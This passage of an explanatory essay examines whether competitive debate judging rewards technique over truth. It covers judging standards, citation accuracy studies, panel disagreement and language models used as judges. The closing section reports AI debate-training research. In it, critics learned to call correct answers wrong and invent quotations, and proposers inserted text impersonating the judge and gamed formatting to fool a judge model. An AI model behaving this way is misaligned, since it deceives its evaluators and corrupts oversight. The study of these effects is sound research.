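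Fast debate also affects who judges, because it drives away judges who can't keep up. Brooks knew bright scholars who had concluded that they could not judge National Debate Tournament rounds and wanted nothing more to do with them. With few exceptions, he wrote, debaters preferred a first-year graduate student who had just stopped debating as a judge to the author of one of the best textbooks on argumentation. As the slower judges leave, debaters have less reason to slow down, and the next increase in speed drives out a few more judges.

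Letting teams rank and strike judges makes this easier, but it can't be the whole explanation, because public forum was still assigning judges at random three years before McCordick described it as markedly faster. Random assignment doesn't help much if the judging pool fills up with former debaters.

### Camps, travel and ambition

Roberts hoped that public forum would suit students who did not want to attend a summer camp, miss school or compete every weekend. These demands were barriers to entry and could also be causes of the drift. A student who debates only nearby schools may never meet a very fast opponent. Once the best teams travel to the same tournaments, a tactic that works in one state can spread to others within a season.

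Smith put camps first among the causes he identified. He wrote that students came home with tubs of prepared arguments for any occasion and a clipped style that no outsider could follow. The students who could attend were mostly affluent and tended to come from schools that could afford to compete nationally. By 2017, according to McCordick, there were dozens of camps, including one that promised to take students "from novice to nationals", and companies were selling bundles of ready-made evidence.

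The kind of student a format attracts probably matters as well. Brooks wondered whether CEDA's weaker debating came from inexperienced students, lighter coaching or a more relaxed attitude. The format was open to people with part-time jobs and no high school training, whereas he thought the National Debate Tournament spent too much money on a few students who already had plenty. Some of CEDA's early slowness may have come from beginners, who would have sped up as they improved. Its success also attracted more serious competitors. By Monroe's time, very few colleges still competed in the National Debate Tournament format, so an ambitious student had little choice but to join CEDA.

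But many people moved to CEDA because they disliked the older style, and their preferences were not enough to keep CEDA slow.

These causes are hard to separate from judging, because the same former debaters often teach at the camps, write the evidence that companies sell, coach teams and judge the rounds. But judges probably matter most. A camp can teach a student to read 300 words a minute, but a student who does that in front of three parent judges will lose, and next year's campers will want to learn something else. If so, camps and travel mainly affect how fast a winning tactic spreads. A tournament that still assigns parents and former debaters to rounds at random could test this easily by recording the same teams in front of both kinds of judge.

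### What lay judges reward

Slower debate is easier for outsiders to check, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. Durkee favoured the new event and expected its judges to ask themselves how they felt about the topic and which debater seemed more trustworthy. Durkee thought the impression a speaker made would count for more than how the arguments stood in the judge's notes, and therefore recommended telling personal stories, using memorable statistics, repeating points often and answering only one or two of the opponents' points.

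A judge like this is unlikely to vote for an argument because somebody forgot to answer it in a fast speech, but may well miss a false statistic if the student who quotes it seems sincere. Durkee also doubted the theory behind the ban on experienced judges, pointing out that ignorance of a subject doesn't help anyone reason about it.

Debaters can also study lay judges, even though these judges rarely publish paradigms. Durkee suggested that coaches find out a judge's occupation, political affiliation or civic club and use this to prepare the team, and that debaters watch the judge's face during the speeches and adjust to what they saw. A team defending national health insurance in front of a shop owner might talk mostly about what small businesses pay to insure their staff, and leave out waiting times unless the other side brought them up.

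## Is parliamentary debate any different?

Parliamentary debaters read little or no quoted evidence, so they can't win by presenting large amounts of it. Of the format's two main branches, the American one adopted much of policy debate's speed and technical argument, while the British one kept more emphasis on ordinary persuasion. In both, judges have very little chance to check whether a factual claim is true.

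The World Universities Debating Championship uses the British format. The first championship took place in Glasgow in January 1981 with 43 teams from seven countries, and the event now attracts more than 400 teams from 80 countries, according to Debate Korea.

### An imaginary lay judge

British Parliamentary debate asks its judges, many of them former debaters, to imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter", whereas public forum's founders tried to recruit ordinary citizens as judges. The standard dates back to the first edition of the World Universities Debating Championship's rules, which senior judges compiled for the 2015 event in Malaysia and which circulates as WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023). This voter has no prior opinion on the topic, knows a fair amount about the world without being a specialist, and does not fall for logical fallacies. The manual concedes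 that hardly anybody is really like this.

The voter therefore reasons much better than the jurors Durkee expected in public forum, who would judge by which speaker seemed trustworthy. A judge may not excuse a bad argument on the grounds that an ordinary voter would have fallen for it.

According to WUDC, the organisers overhauled the manual in 2021, and the team running the 2026 championship in Sofia updated it again. The voter was kept in the overhaul but seems to have become less well informed. In 2015 the voter read newspapers often and in depth. In a 2024 manual from Pusat Prestasi Nasional, an Indonesian government body that follows the championship's rules, the voter regularly reads the front pages and world section of a major international publication but does not memorise them.

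A Spanish-language version in debateUP's *Documentos importantes para tu participación* (2025), the rules for a Peruvian university tournament, gives an example of what such a person would accept. The voter knows that North Korea tests nuclear weapons but not how the tests turned out, so a debater can take the tests for granted but has to support any claim about their results.

Judges have to set aside specialist knowledge that the voter would lack. A health economist who knows how long it takes to train American doctors can't use that knowledge, just as in a policy round. But the voter doesn't have to believe everything the debaters say, which is the main difference from the strict rule on dropped arguments.

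Under the manual, judges should give an unanswered claim some credit as long as it is not wildly implausible or contradictory. A seriously implausible claim gives "weak, if any, support" to an argument even when nobody replies, and opponents can reasonably ignore it if it was a minor part of the speech. But if a team builds its whole case on such a claim, opponents are supposed to rebut it, because they can't expect judges to do so for them.

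The voter would give no credit to the claim that "USFG" stands for the United States Facetors Guild, since it contradicts common knowledge. The claim that medical schools could expand over ten years sounds reasonable, so it would count if nobody answered it. The five-step chain to nuclear war is harder to assess. A judge could call it seriously implausible and give it almost no credit, or could decide that the team deserves more because its opponents spent no time on its central argument. The judge still has discretion, but less than Engel wanted, because the test is what a newspaper reader would find absurd, not what the judge thinks.

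The manual also reduces the reward for speed. The number of arguments a speaker makes doesn't count in itself, nor does cleverness or novelty. A judge who can't understand an argument after a real effort can't find it persuasive.

### Ranking four teams

Four teams of two take part in each British Parliamentary debate, with two teams on each side. The opening teams speak first, and the closing teams follow with new material. Each person gives one seven-minute speech. The judges rank the teams from first to fourth. Under debateUP's rules, first place earns three points, second two, third one and last none.

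Here is how a panel might rank an invented round on national health insurance.

| Team | Main argument | What happened to it | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening Government | Uninsured people put off treatment until it is too late. | Nobody answered it. | 1st |
| Opening Opposition | Waiting times would grow. | Closing Government answered part of it. | 2nd |
| Closing Opposition | The cost would start a civil war. | Nobody answered it. The team also rebutted Closing Government well. | 3rd |
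| Closing Government | Workers could leave bad jobs without losing their insurance. | Closing Opposition argued convincingly that few would move. | 4th |

A strict policy judge might have ranked Closing Opposition first, since a civil war outweighs everything else and nobody disputed the argument. Under the manual, the civil war argument earns very little credit, and Closing Opposition finishes above Closing Government because of its rebuttal.

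The government side has both the best and the worst team in the room, so there is no winning side, and the result would be hard to read as a verdict on national health insurance.

Judges on a parliamentary panel discuss the debate and try to agree on the teams' ranking, voting if they can't. Policy judges on a panel normally fill in their ballots without conferring. Discussion can correct a judge who misheard an argument or relied on private knowledge, but it also lets a confident judge sway the others.

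Some teams never get a full chance to answer each other. Opening Government finishes both its speeches before Closing Opposition begins, so it can respond only with a point of information, an interruption of up to 15 seconds that the speaker may refuse. Speakers should accept at least one, and under the manual, deliberately shutting out a team whose material matters counts as very unpersuasive. When two teams couldn't reply to each other, judges have to estimate how well each team's arguments would have survived a reply. Many policy judges would call this intervention, and the manual allows it only as a last resort.

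Having two teams on each side also discourages teams from correcting errors. Closing Government competes with Opening Government for first place but loses credit for contradicting it. Suppose the opening team gives a wrong figure for deaths among the uninsured and the closing team knows the right one. Correcting the figure would mean contradicting its own side, so the closing team will probably say nothing and hope the opposition doesn't notice.

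### How the American branch sped up

The National Parliamentary Debate Association grew out of a group of western American colleges in the early 1990s, around the time Monroe found that CEDA had become hard to tell apart from older college debate. Under its rules, debaters can't bring published material into the round and are supposed to rely on what an educated, well-informed citizen would know.

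But the format kept a lopsided order of speeches. The opposition gives its eight-minute second constructive and four-minute rebuttal back to back, and one government speaker then has five minutes to answer all 12 minutes of argument. In high school policy debate, a speaker has five minutes to answer 13, so the pressure to talk fast is almost the same.

The ban on published material also left most of policy debate's technical arguments available. Debaters don't need quoted evidence to argue that the plan falls outside the topic, propose a counterplan, or object that the other team broke a rule of fair debate. Short preparation time may have made some of these arguments more attractive. A team that hears the topic 20 minutes before the round can't research it, but can use a critique of capitalism that it has practised for months and that applies to almost any topic.

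Coaches and judges who had learned to debate in policy or CEDA brought their habits to parliamentary debate, including the flow and the treatment of dropped arguments. Some now advertise these habits. One judge opens a summary for parliamentary debaters with "Tech over truth".

Neither branch uses cards, so banning them can't explain why the British branch stayed slower. Its judging standard is a plausible explanation, because a judge who follows the manual gives no extra credit for a tenth argument. The championship also assigns judges centrally, so teams can't use rankings to get a judge who likes speed. But the formats also differ in that each British speaker gives only one speech. Many speakers and judges at the world championship use English as a second language, which would give debaters good reason to slow down even without the imaginary-voter standard.

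### What pays when nobody reads evidence

In policy debate, opponents can ask to see the original source, so a debater who invents one risks losing the round. A parliamentary debater can claim that waiting times doubled in some country after a health reform without having a source to show. Opponents can't look the claim up, since the Indonesian manual bans the internet during preparation, and the judge isn't supposed to use specialist knowledge. If the other team says the claim is false, the judge can only decide which team's assertion sounds more likely.

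To limit this, the British manual tells debaters to explain their examples instead of merely citing them. Just mentioning a country or the "Laffer curve", an economic theory about tax rates and revenue, earns nothing. This makes a bare statistic less useful but increases the value of a plausible explanation. A debater could explain clearly why free appointments would make people visit doctors more often and so double the waits, and the voter might well believe it without knowing whether waits really doubled.

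Debaters can also prepare arguments to reuse on many topics. One who has learned to argue that bans drive a trade underground can use it against banning gambling, drugs or cigarettes. The argument is stronger for some bans than for others. A ban on gambling could well lead to illegal casinos, but a ban on lead in petrol was never very likely to create a black market. With only 15 minutes to prepare, neither the team using the argument nor its opponents have much time to work out whether it fits the topic.

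Tournaments differ in what material they let teams use. The Indonesian manual allows printed and written material during preparation and the debate. At WSDC, the world championship for school students, teams preparing for surprise topics can't bring prepared cases, files of facts or notes from earlier debates into the preparation room. They may bring blank paper, dictionaries, and either an almanac or a one-volume encyclopaedia. This stops them from reading out a stock argument, but they can still use one they remember.

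The first government team also gets to define the topic. Debaters call an unfair definition a squirrel. In an example used to teach beginners, the topic is a ban on gambling. The team argues that driving fast is gambling with people's lives and proposes to stop cars from going over 40 miles an hour. Hardly any judge would accept this. Snider (2014) warned school debaters in *Snider Training for WSDC Impromptu Motions 2014* that judges punish definitions that make the topic much narrower or easier to win, and that surprising the judges is unwise.

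Mildly unfair definitions are harder for judges to punish. A team could define national health insurance as a scheme that begins with children, which is a sensible way to introduce it. But children need relatively little hospital care, so the definition also weakens the opposition's argument about waiting times before anyone has made it.

### Fluency, language and gender

Judges in the British format are supposed to count style only to the extent that it conveys reasons. The manual tells them that everyone has an accent and that a strong one is not bad style. But it also encourages vivid language. Its example contrasts a dry phrase about "subsistence level deprivation" in the poorest groups with a warning that a policy will push impoverished and neglected people into life-threatening poverty. The warning is easier to understand and care about, but it gives no more reason to believe that the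 policy would harm these people. It also adds the claim that they are neglected. A debater who can find such wording instantly, in a second or third language, has a considerable advantage.

The championship holds separate knockout rounds for people who speak English as a second or foreign language. When the manual first appeared, 48 teams usually advanced in the open competition, 16 in the second-language one and eight in the foreign-language one. These categories show that organisers expected language to matter, but they don't measure how much of the difference comes from judges and how much from the difficulty of arguing in another language.

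An analysis of the European championships from 2001 to 2013 and the 2013 world championship found that men's speeches scored an average of 1.2 points more per round than women's, on a 100-point scale. At those averages, a team of two men would score about 22 more points over nine rounds than a team of two women. Speaker points break ties in team points, so a gap of that size could decide who advances.

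The gap was far too consistent to be due to chance, but it doesn't by itself show that judges would give the same speech a lower mark if a woman delivered it. Women might, for example, have had less experience or coaching on average. Comparing scores for identical speeches in male and female voices would separate these explanations better than tournament records can.

Speaking order could matter too. Closing teams have heard most of the debate before they speak, while opening teams get the first choice of arguments. Judges are supposed to allow for which teams had a chance to answer each other, but to do that they have to estimate how a team would have replied.

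### The 2021 dispute

In 2021, a debating championship in the British format aimed to interest competitive debaters in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to find the best ways of doing good. The event led to an argument about whether debating teaches people to reason badly. A critic within the movement objected that Goodhart's law had thoroughly corrupted competitive debate.

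The critic pointed to policy rounds in which teams argued about the institution of debate instead of the topic. In the critic's own school debates, speakers didn't talk fast, but they relied on terrible studies whose methods nobody could effectively challenge, and they kept their arguments obscure until the last minute so that opponents couldn't respond. The critic also worried that debaters might come to believe what they had practised saying.

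A former British Parliamentary debater, who had spent more time judging than speaking, replied that these were mostly faults of other formats. The debater argued that the "ordinary intelligent voter" standard was "basically designed to be hard to Goodhart", and that a judge applying it would not have rewarded the tactics the critic described. The debater also looked through recent world finals and found that the speakers came close to debating debate itself in only one, which was about whether university debating had done more harm than good.

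The defender also said that debating had taught them to state an opponent's case about as well as the opponent could. Hearing better debaters argue persuasively for a position, and then just as persuasively against it, had taught the defender to distrust the feeling of being convinced. The defender thought that debaters who regularly have to switch sides are unlikely to end up believing everything they say.

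The defender conceded several weaknesses. With only fifteen minutes to prepare, debaters use very little evidence. Judges sometimes reward lines that merely please the audience, although they are told not to. Debaters rarely admit that they have lost a point, because it is more effective to argue that they would win even if the other side were right about it. The defender's experience was also eight to twelve years old, and the defender suspected that standards at the top had since declined.

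The critic then watched four British Parliamentary debates at double speed. They looked less distorted than policy rounds at first, but on closer inspection the critic doubted they were much better. The critic still did not want to abolish debate, and expected to help create more of it within the movement if organisers could avoid these problems.

Neither side's evidence could settle the question. Looking through the finals is a reasonable way to find out whether debaters stick to the topic, and the defender had the better case on that narrower point, but it can't show whether the facts in those speeches were right. The critic's four debates were a small sample, and somebody who already expects bad reasoning will probably find it. A more useful test would check every factual claim in a set of world championship speeches to see whether the higher-ranked teams made fewer false ones.

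### When language models rate the speeches

Researchers have also asked language models to judge debate speeches. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches, averaging just over 600 words, on 76 topics. Expert human debaters had given 152 of them, and older computer systems had produced the rest. For each speech, 15 people had rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.

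The researchers gave 23 language models much the same instructions. Some agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The stronger models tended to rank the speeches much as people did but gave lower marks, especially to the computer-written ones. One large model gave the human experts' speeches about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human raters' average.

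The researchers then had GPT-4.1, a much newer OpenAI model, write 152 speeches, two for each topic. Five models whose ratings had agreed well with people's in the first test scored the speeches, and all five rated them higher on average than the human experts' speeches. One of the five was a smaller version of GPT-4.1 and might have favoured writing by a related model, but models from other companies also rated GPT-4.1's speeches higher.

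No people rated the new speeches. The five model judges had matched human opinion on older material, but that material contained nothing like GPT-4.1's polished prose, so they might not match it here. The comparison also put the human debaters at a disadvantage, because their speeches were transcripts of live speech, while GPT-4.1 wrote neat paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary. A listener might not have noticed the difference in layout, but a model reading the text could. Sternlicht and colleagues analysed one judge's explanations and found that clarity and coherence were among the main strengths cited for GPT-4.1.

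The ratings are reasonable evidence that GPT-4.1 can write an opening speech that other models rate above an expert's. They are much weaker evidence of debating skill, since GPT-4.1 never had to defend a speech against a reply. They also can't show which speeches were more accurate, because each judge gave a single mark for style, relevance, strength of argument and factual accuracy. A fluent speech with a false statistic could easily outscore a clumsy one that got its facts right.

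## Does the record show that technique beats truth?

No published study seems to have examined how often the less accurate side wins a student debate. Researchers have measured how fast winners speak, checked quotations against their sources, and compared results by side. Their findings help explain what judges reward, but nobody in these studies knew which side was right.

### Speed, evidence and jargon

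In 1979, Janet Vasilius and Dan DeStephen tested the popular picture of a winning debater. They expected tournament success to correlate with fast speech, large amounts of evidence and heavy use of jargon, and expected these three habits to correlate with each other. They found no support for either expectation.

Their result and the long rise in speed at the National Debate Tournament could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Speed can be necessary for winning and still not separate winners from losers if all the teams are about equally fast. Suppose every serious team at a tournament speaks at 300 to 310 words a minute. In a five-minute rebuttal, the fastest speaker gets only 50 more words than the slowest, or about ten seconds of speech, which is unlikely to decide many rounds. A debater speaking at 150 words a minute might still lose badly, but no such debater is in the sample.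 This similarity between teams would also hide any link between speed, evidence and jargon.

Comparisons between levels of debate give a different result. *Variables That Affect Success in Debate* (Shelton, 1983) cites a 1971 count by James Benson, in which college debaters who reached the knockout rounds of major tournaments used about 25% more evidence than other debaters with at least a year's experience, and nearly 60% more than novices. Better debaters probably also do more research, so this doesn't prove that the extra evidence won them rounds.

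Vasilius and DeStephen explained their result differently, suggesting that the quantity of evidence may not matter much to a judge who has to decide immediately. That fits poorly with the national championship, where Southworth recalled that nearly every judge was reading some cards by 1975. It could still be right about ordinary tournaments with less time between rounds.

Shelton also collected ballots from 42 debates at a Northwestern University tournament in February 1983. Judges had marked the debaters on analysis, reasoning, evidence, organisation, refutation and delivery. Using these marks, Shelton could tell winners from losers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Winners did not score significantly higher on delivery. Shelton cites two earlier researchers who found that winners stood out most in refutation, as one would expect if judges decide rounds by which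 arguments the other side answered.

These marks are weak evidence, because the judge who chose the winner also filled in the boxes and could have raised the winner's marks afterwards. None of the six boxes is for the truth of the debater's claims. A judge might penalise a false claim under "evidence" or "reasoning", but only if they noticed it was false.

An experiment William Dresser published in 1963 comes closer to the question by comparing satisfactory and unsatisfactory evidence in a persuasive speech. He concluded that carefully tested evidence was useful because it helped speakers explore their subject intelligently, not because it made them more persuasive. If debate judges react the same way, a debater gains little from finding a better source unless an opponent attacks the worse one. But Dresser studied a speech, and the case for debate depends on opponents attacking weak evidence.

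### Checking the quotations

Researchers can check whether debaters quote their sources accurately without settling which side was right. For *Verifiability and Veracity of Evidence at the South Dakota State High School Debate Tournament*, Rist (1981) recorded eight knockout debates from the 1980 state championship, transcribed every citation and looked up the sources in the library. He had told coaches and judges that the study was about the order of arguments, so the debaters had no special reason to be careful.

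The debaters cited evidence 336 times. Rist could check a magazine quotation only if the speaker gave the magazine's name and the exact date, and he set similar conditions for books and government documents. Only 92 citations (27%) met these conditions.

| Result for the 92 checkable citations | Number |
|---|---|
| Speaker changed the wording | 24 |
| Change may have altered the meaning (included in the 24) | 5 |
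| Cited issue did not exist | 3 |
| Issue existed but the quotation was not in it | 2 |

Most of the changes were harmless, such as "is" for "was" in a sentence about 1970. Others made a claim sound more certain. For example, *Newsweek* had reported a CIA estimate that the Soviet Union would be importing oil by the mid-1980s, but a debater read that the CIA "is convinced" of it. A speaker attributed another quotation to an article in *U.S. News & World Report*, but Rist found that it came from an advertisement in the magazine paid for by Mobil Oil.

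Rist could not find five of the quotations, and five others may have changed the original meaning. Together these make ten serious problems in 92 citations, or about 11%. Rist accepted that carelessness might explain much of what he found. For example, a student who copies down the wrong date will appear to have cited a magazine that doesn't exist. Nobody could check the other 244 citations, so their rate could be higher or lower.

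A debater who quoted a mistaken economist word for word would have passed this check. Rist also did not report whether the teams that misquoted their sources won more often, so the study can't show that misquoting helped teams win.

### Do the rules make debaters accurate?

The American Forensic Association, a body of college debate coaches and teachers, adopted a code in 1972 that banned fabricated and distorted evidence. *Debate community perceptions of the ethicality of evidence use* (Keeshan, 1979) describes the enforcement procedure. Somebody with proof had to write to a committee chairman, and the association's president then appointed a board of three. A guilty verdict needed two votes, and any penalty needed all three. The board could censure a school publicly or bar a team from the National Debate Tournament. When Keeshan wrote, nobody had ever used the procedure.

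A 1977 revision gave the job to the judge in the room, who was to vote against the offending team and give the guilty speaker zero points. In a survey of judges and debaters at that year's National Debate Tournament, which Keeshan also describes, only half of respondents chose an automatic loss as the penalty for fabricated evidence, and 39% chose it for gross distortion. Others preferred lighter penalties, such as disregarding the evidence, or heavier ones, such as a ban.

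High school rules are now more detailed. The National Speech & Debate Association treats adding words to a quotation without brackets as distortion, and a debater who paraphrases must be able to show the exact lines in the original. But its *Debate Evidence Rules* (2015) required a speaker to say only the author's surname and the year aloud. Thirty-two of the citations that Rist found impossible to trace gave a name and a year. Opponents today can check citations more easily than Rist could, because they usually have the full card in the speech document.

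Clipping, or secretly skipping words, is harder to catch from the document alone. The 3NR's *How to Never Clip Cards* (2014) describes the problem as widespread and blames judges for tolerating unclear speech. It warns that even honest students can be accused if nobody can make out their words, and advises them to put clarity ahead of speed. The claim that clipping is widespread is a coach's impression rather than a count, but somebody could check it fairly easily by comparing recordings with the speech documents.

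### Winning on both sides

The best teams win much more than half their debates while arguing both sides of the resolution. Rafael Pierry and Giorgio Rabbini of the University of Michigan won all 40 of their preliminary debates in 2021–22, according to the National Debate Tournament's *2022 NDT Alumni News* (2022). Since preliminary rounds divide the sides about evenly, they must have won around 20 debates for the resolution and 20 against it. If judges had voted for whichever side was true, the pair would have won only about half of these debates, however good they were.

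A University of Kansas team went into the 2025 championship with 71 wins and 11 losses, according to the National Debate Tournament's *2025 NDT Alumni News* (2025). Skill mattered more than side, because even if the team had debated each side 41 times and lost all 11 debates on the same side, it would still have won 30 debates on that side.

This doesn't prove that judges were indifferent to truth. Organisers choose topics with good evidence on both sides, so neither side should be plainly false. The affirmative also picks its own plan, so a team may defend a sensible plan in the morning and attack another team's foolish one in the afternoon. A strong team could even win on both sides by being more accurate than its opponents each time, if it found the best true arguments for each side.

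Older studies found little sign that the affirmative or the negative had an advantage. Shelton cites William Halstead's 1940 analysis of 1,320 debates, which found no general advantage for either side but suggested that one might have a slight edge on a particular question. Charles Wise found in 1971 that the two sides won about equally often over a year. Sidney Hill's 1973 dissertation also found no significant effect of side on results.

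Halstead's sample was large enough to be informative about debates in general. If neither side had an advantage, the affirmative's share of the 1,320 wins would usually fall between about 47% and 53%. In a sample as small as Shelton's 42 debates, that share could easily fall anywhere from 35% to 65% by chance, so a study that size could miss a big advantage.

But an even split could come from judges who followed the truth perfectly, if half the affirmative plans were good, or from judges who ignored the truth altogether.

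Results for many topics in the same format would help separate the effect of the topic from that of speech order, which stays the same across topics. Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, have built an open dataset that could be used for this. They say it covers college Lincoln-Douglas debate and includes tests for side bias over twelve years, overall and on particular topics. If the negative's advantage rose and fell with the topic, speech order could not be the only cause. The merits of the topics might explain the variation, but so might their wording or the amount of research available to each side.

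### How often judges agree

When judges of the same debate vote for different teams, at least one of them is wrong about who won. The table shows the votes for the finalists in the knockout rounds of two recent national championships.

| Round | Dartmouth, 2022 | Michigan, 2022 | Binghamton, 2025 | Kansas, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 32 | 4–1 | Bye | 4–1 | Bye |
| Last 16 | 3–2 | Unanimous | 4–1 | 5–0 |
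| Quarter-final | 4–1 | Unanimous | 3–2 | 3–2 |
| Semi-final | 3–2 | Unanimous | 6–3 | 4–1 |
| Final | Won 4–3 | Lost 3–4 | Won 3–2 | Lost 2–3 |

Only four of these 16 debates were unanimous. On average, the winning team got about 76% of the panel's votes, only a little above the 69% it would average if five judges voted at random. Even if the majority was always right, about a quarter of a typical panel was wrong.

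These teams were among the best in the country, so many of their debates were probably close. Judges would surely agree more often when a champion meets a beginner. Other finals have also had clearer results, such as Wake Forest's win by four votes to one in 2023, according to the National Debate Tournament's *2023 NDT Alumni News* (2023). But knockout judges are those who remain after the teams' rankings and vetoes, so one might have expected them to have more in common.

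The 2025 final suggests one reason why they disagree. Kansas proposed a carbon tax on private jets, superyachts and other luxuries. Binghamton argued that Kansas's whole way of debating ignored the marginalisation of Black people, and that the judges should impose a "luxury tax" on the Kansas debate programme. It did not ask them to decide whether the carbon tax was a good idea. Each judge had to decide which question mattered before deciding who had answered it better, so the three votes for Binghamton are not evidence that the carbon tax was a bad policy.

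The 2022 final involved a more factual dispute. Dartmouth argued that its plan would reduce aviation's contribution to global warming. Michigan replied that warming was good because it would help Siberian farming, revive Canada's economy and so keep Quebec from seceding, and uncover rare minerals in Greenland. This contradicts the mainstream scientific view that warming is harmful, yet Michigan came within one vote of the championship. The three judges who voted for Michigan need not have believed its argument. The round is an example of technique nearly winning with an implausible claim, but it is only one round, and Dartmouth won it.

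Some disagreement may have nothing to do with the arguments. Shelton found that the result depended partly on the combination of the debaters' gender and whether they came from the judge's district. Earlier research on geography was inconsistent. William Brooks reported in 1971 that distance was related to decisions in five of six tournaments, while Hill found that within a district, being close to the judge seemed to hurt a team.

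Agreement between judges wouldn't prove accuracy either, because five strict judges could all accept the same false claim if nobody answered it. Predicting results has the same limitation. *A Comparative Analysis of the Accuracy of Win-Loss Records, Speaker Rank Totals* (1979) used 929 debates to test which tournament records best predicted who would win. A record that predicts well shows that judges consistently reward something, but that something could be accuracy, quick answers or a pleasant voice.

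### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would need questions with known answers. Whether to adopt national health insurance isn't such a question, but researchers could ask whether waiting times for hip operations rose in a particular country in the five years after a reform, look up the answer, and choose judges who didn't know it. AI researchers have already run similar experiments.

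The debaters would work from a fixed packet of sources that included good and misleading evidence for both answers. If they could use other sources, one side could read out the official figure, and the round would test only whether the judge believed it. Each team would argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, so that a strong team could not make the truth look more persuasive than it was.

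The researchers would then count how often the right side won. They would also need other judges to answer the same questions from the packet alone. Suppose those judges were right 65% of the time and the right side won 60% of the debates. The debates would then have made judges less accurate, even though the right side won most of them.

To learn whether training to win judges' votes makes the right side less likely to win, the researchers would run the same debates with novices and with champions. If the right side won 70% of the novices' rounds and 55% of the champions', that would be strong evidence that skill at winning makes results depend less on the truth. If the right side won more often as experience rose, the usual complaint that debate rewards technique over truth would look mistaken, at least for questions like these. Reliably detecting a 15-point gap would take roughly 160 debates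 in each group, and a debate watched by five judges would still count as one.

Researchers could vary speed and judging rules in the same way. They would keep some teams below 150 words a minute and randomly assign strict judges, judges with more discretion and untrained judges. Without random assignment, any difference in results between types of judge might come from the kinds of teams that prefer each type.

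A smaller experiment could directly test the rule on dropped arguments. Researchers would record a debate in which one team makes a true factual claim that the other never answers, then make a second version that replaces it with a false one. Different judges would watch each version. If the votes came out the same, accuracy had made no difference on that point. Researchers would need to test claims that vary in how obviously false they are, because almost anyone would reject the Facetors Guild claim, while a wrong figure for hospital waiting times might fool everybody.

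Some of the material for a study of real speeches already exists. For *DBATES*, Sen, Naven and colleagues (2021) assembled 716 recordings of speeches by 140 debaters at a 2019 North American university championship, each with a score from experienced judges. They measured facial expressions, gaze, voice and word choice, but fact-checkers who didn't know the scores could check the same speeches for accuracy. If accurate speakers scored higher, this might still be because they were better prepared in other ways.

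In policy debate, the National Debate Tournament encourages research at its championship. Researchers must send the director a proposal by 1 February.

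## Do AI debaters trained to win exploit their judges in the same way?

They do in several ways. In experiments from 2026, AI critics learned to call correct answers wrong, invent quotations and save their attack for the last turn, and judges often believed them. Even so, the models proposing the answers usually became more accurate during the same training. Researchers could measure both effects because the questions had known answers, which is rare in student debates.

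### The training loop

AI debate can train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used a simple version of debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Each round had five steps.

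1. The proposer read a mathematics problem and wrote a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic read the solution and wrote a critique of it.
3. The judge, a weaker model, read the problem, the solution and the critique, and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times, because its verdict could vary.
4. The proposer's reward was the share of those votes it won, and the critic got the rest. If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
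5. A training program adjusted the debaters according to their rewards, and the loop began again.

The proposer and the critic were one model with two sets of instructions. In each role it could reason privately before writing what the others saw. The judge stayed fixed, so a trick that fooled it once would keep working. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, because they wanted to imitate tasks that have no answer key.

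In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that after training, the developers keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The developers therefore mostly don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. The post compares the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, though a prosecutor seems closer, since the critic's job is to attack. A debate coach could hardly be so unconcerned about one side lying, because the coach is responsible for what both students learn.

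The main danger is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an accidental case that didn't involve debate. A small model trained on rewards from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, suddenly jumped from about 5% to about 95% on a separate quiz marked by an AI judge. Only 6.7% of the responses marked correct contained the right answer. The model had learned to use headings, bullet points and bold type in a way that led the judge to accept wrong answers. None of the other models the researchers trained showed the same jump.

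### Training without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The larger model solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a proposer with no critic, so the judge saw only the solution. In a third kind of training, they used the true answers as the reward, which gave a rough upper limit on how well the other two could do.

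Counting how often the judge was right would have been a poor way to detect hacking. If 75 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 75% of the time without distinguishing good answers from bad. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge, around 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Let CA and CR be the numbers of correct answers the judge accepts and rejects, and WA and WR the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. The coefficient is then:

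(CA × WR − WA × CR) ÷ √[(CA + WA)(CA + CR)(WR + WA)(WR + CR)]

The table applies it to three invented judges, each of whom sees 75 correct answers and 25 wrong ones.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of verdicts that are right | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70 | 5 | 90% | 0.73 |
| Fooled by proposers | 74 | 23 | 76% | 0.17 |
| Fooled by critics | 30 | 2 | 53% | 0.30 |

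The coefficient drops whichever debater is doing the fooling, and Kenton and colleagues treated a falling coefficient as the sign of reward hacking.

With no critic, the judge's coefficient fell steadily. The proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then declined. The proposer had started inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic, whom the researchers called "Bob". About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

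One problem from late in this training involves a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds nine numbered letters to the pile in order during the day, and by lunchtime the secretary has typed the eighth. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer noted that any of the first seven letters might still be on the pile and answered 2⁷, or 128.

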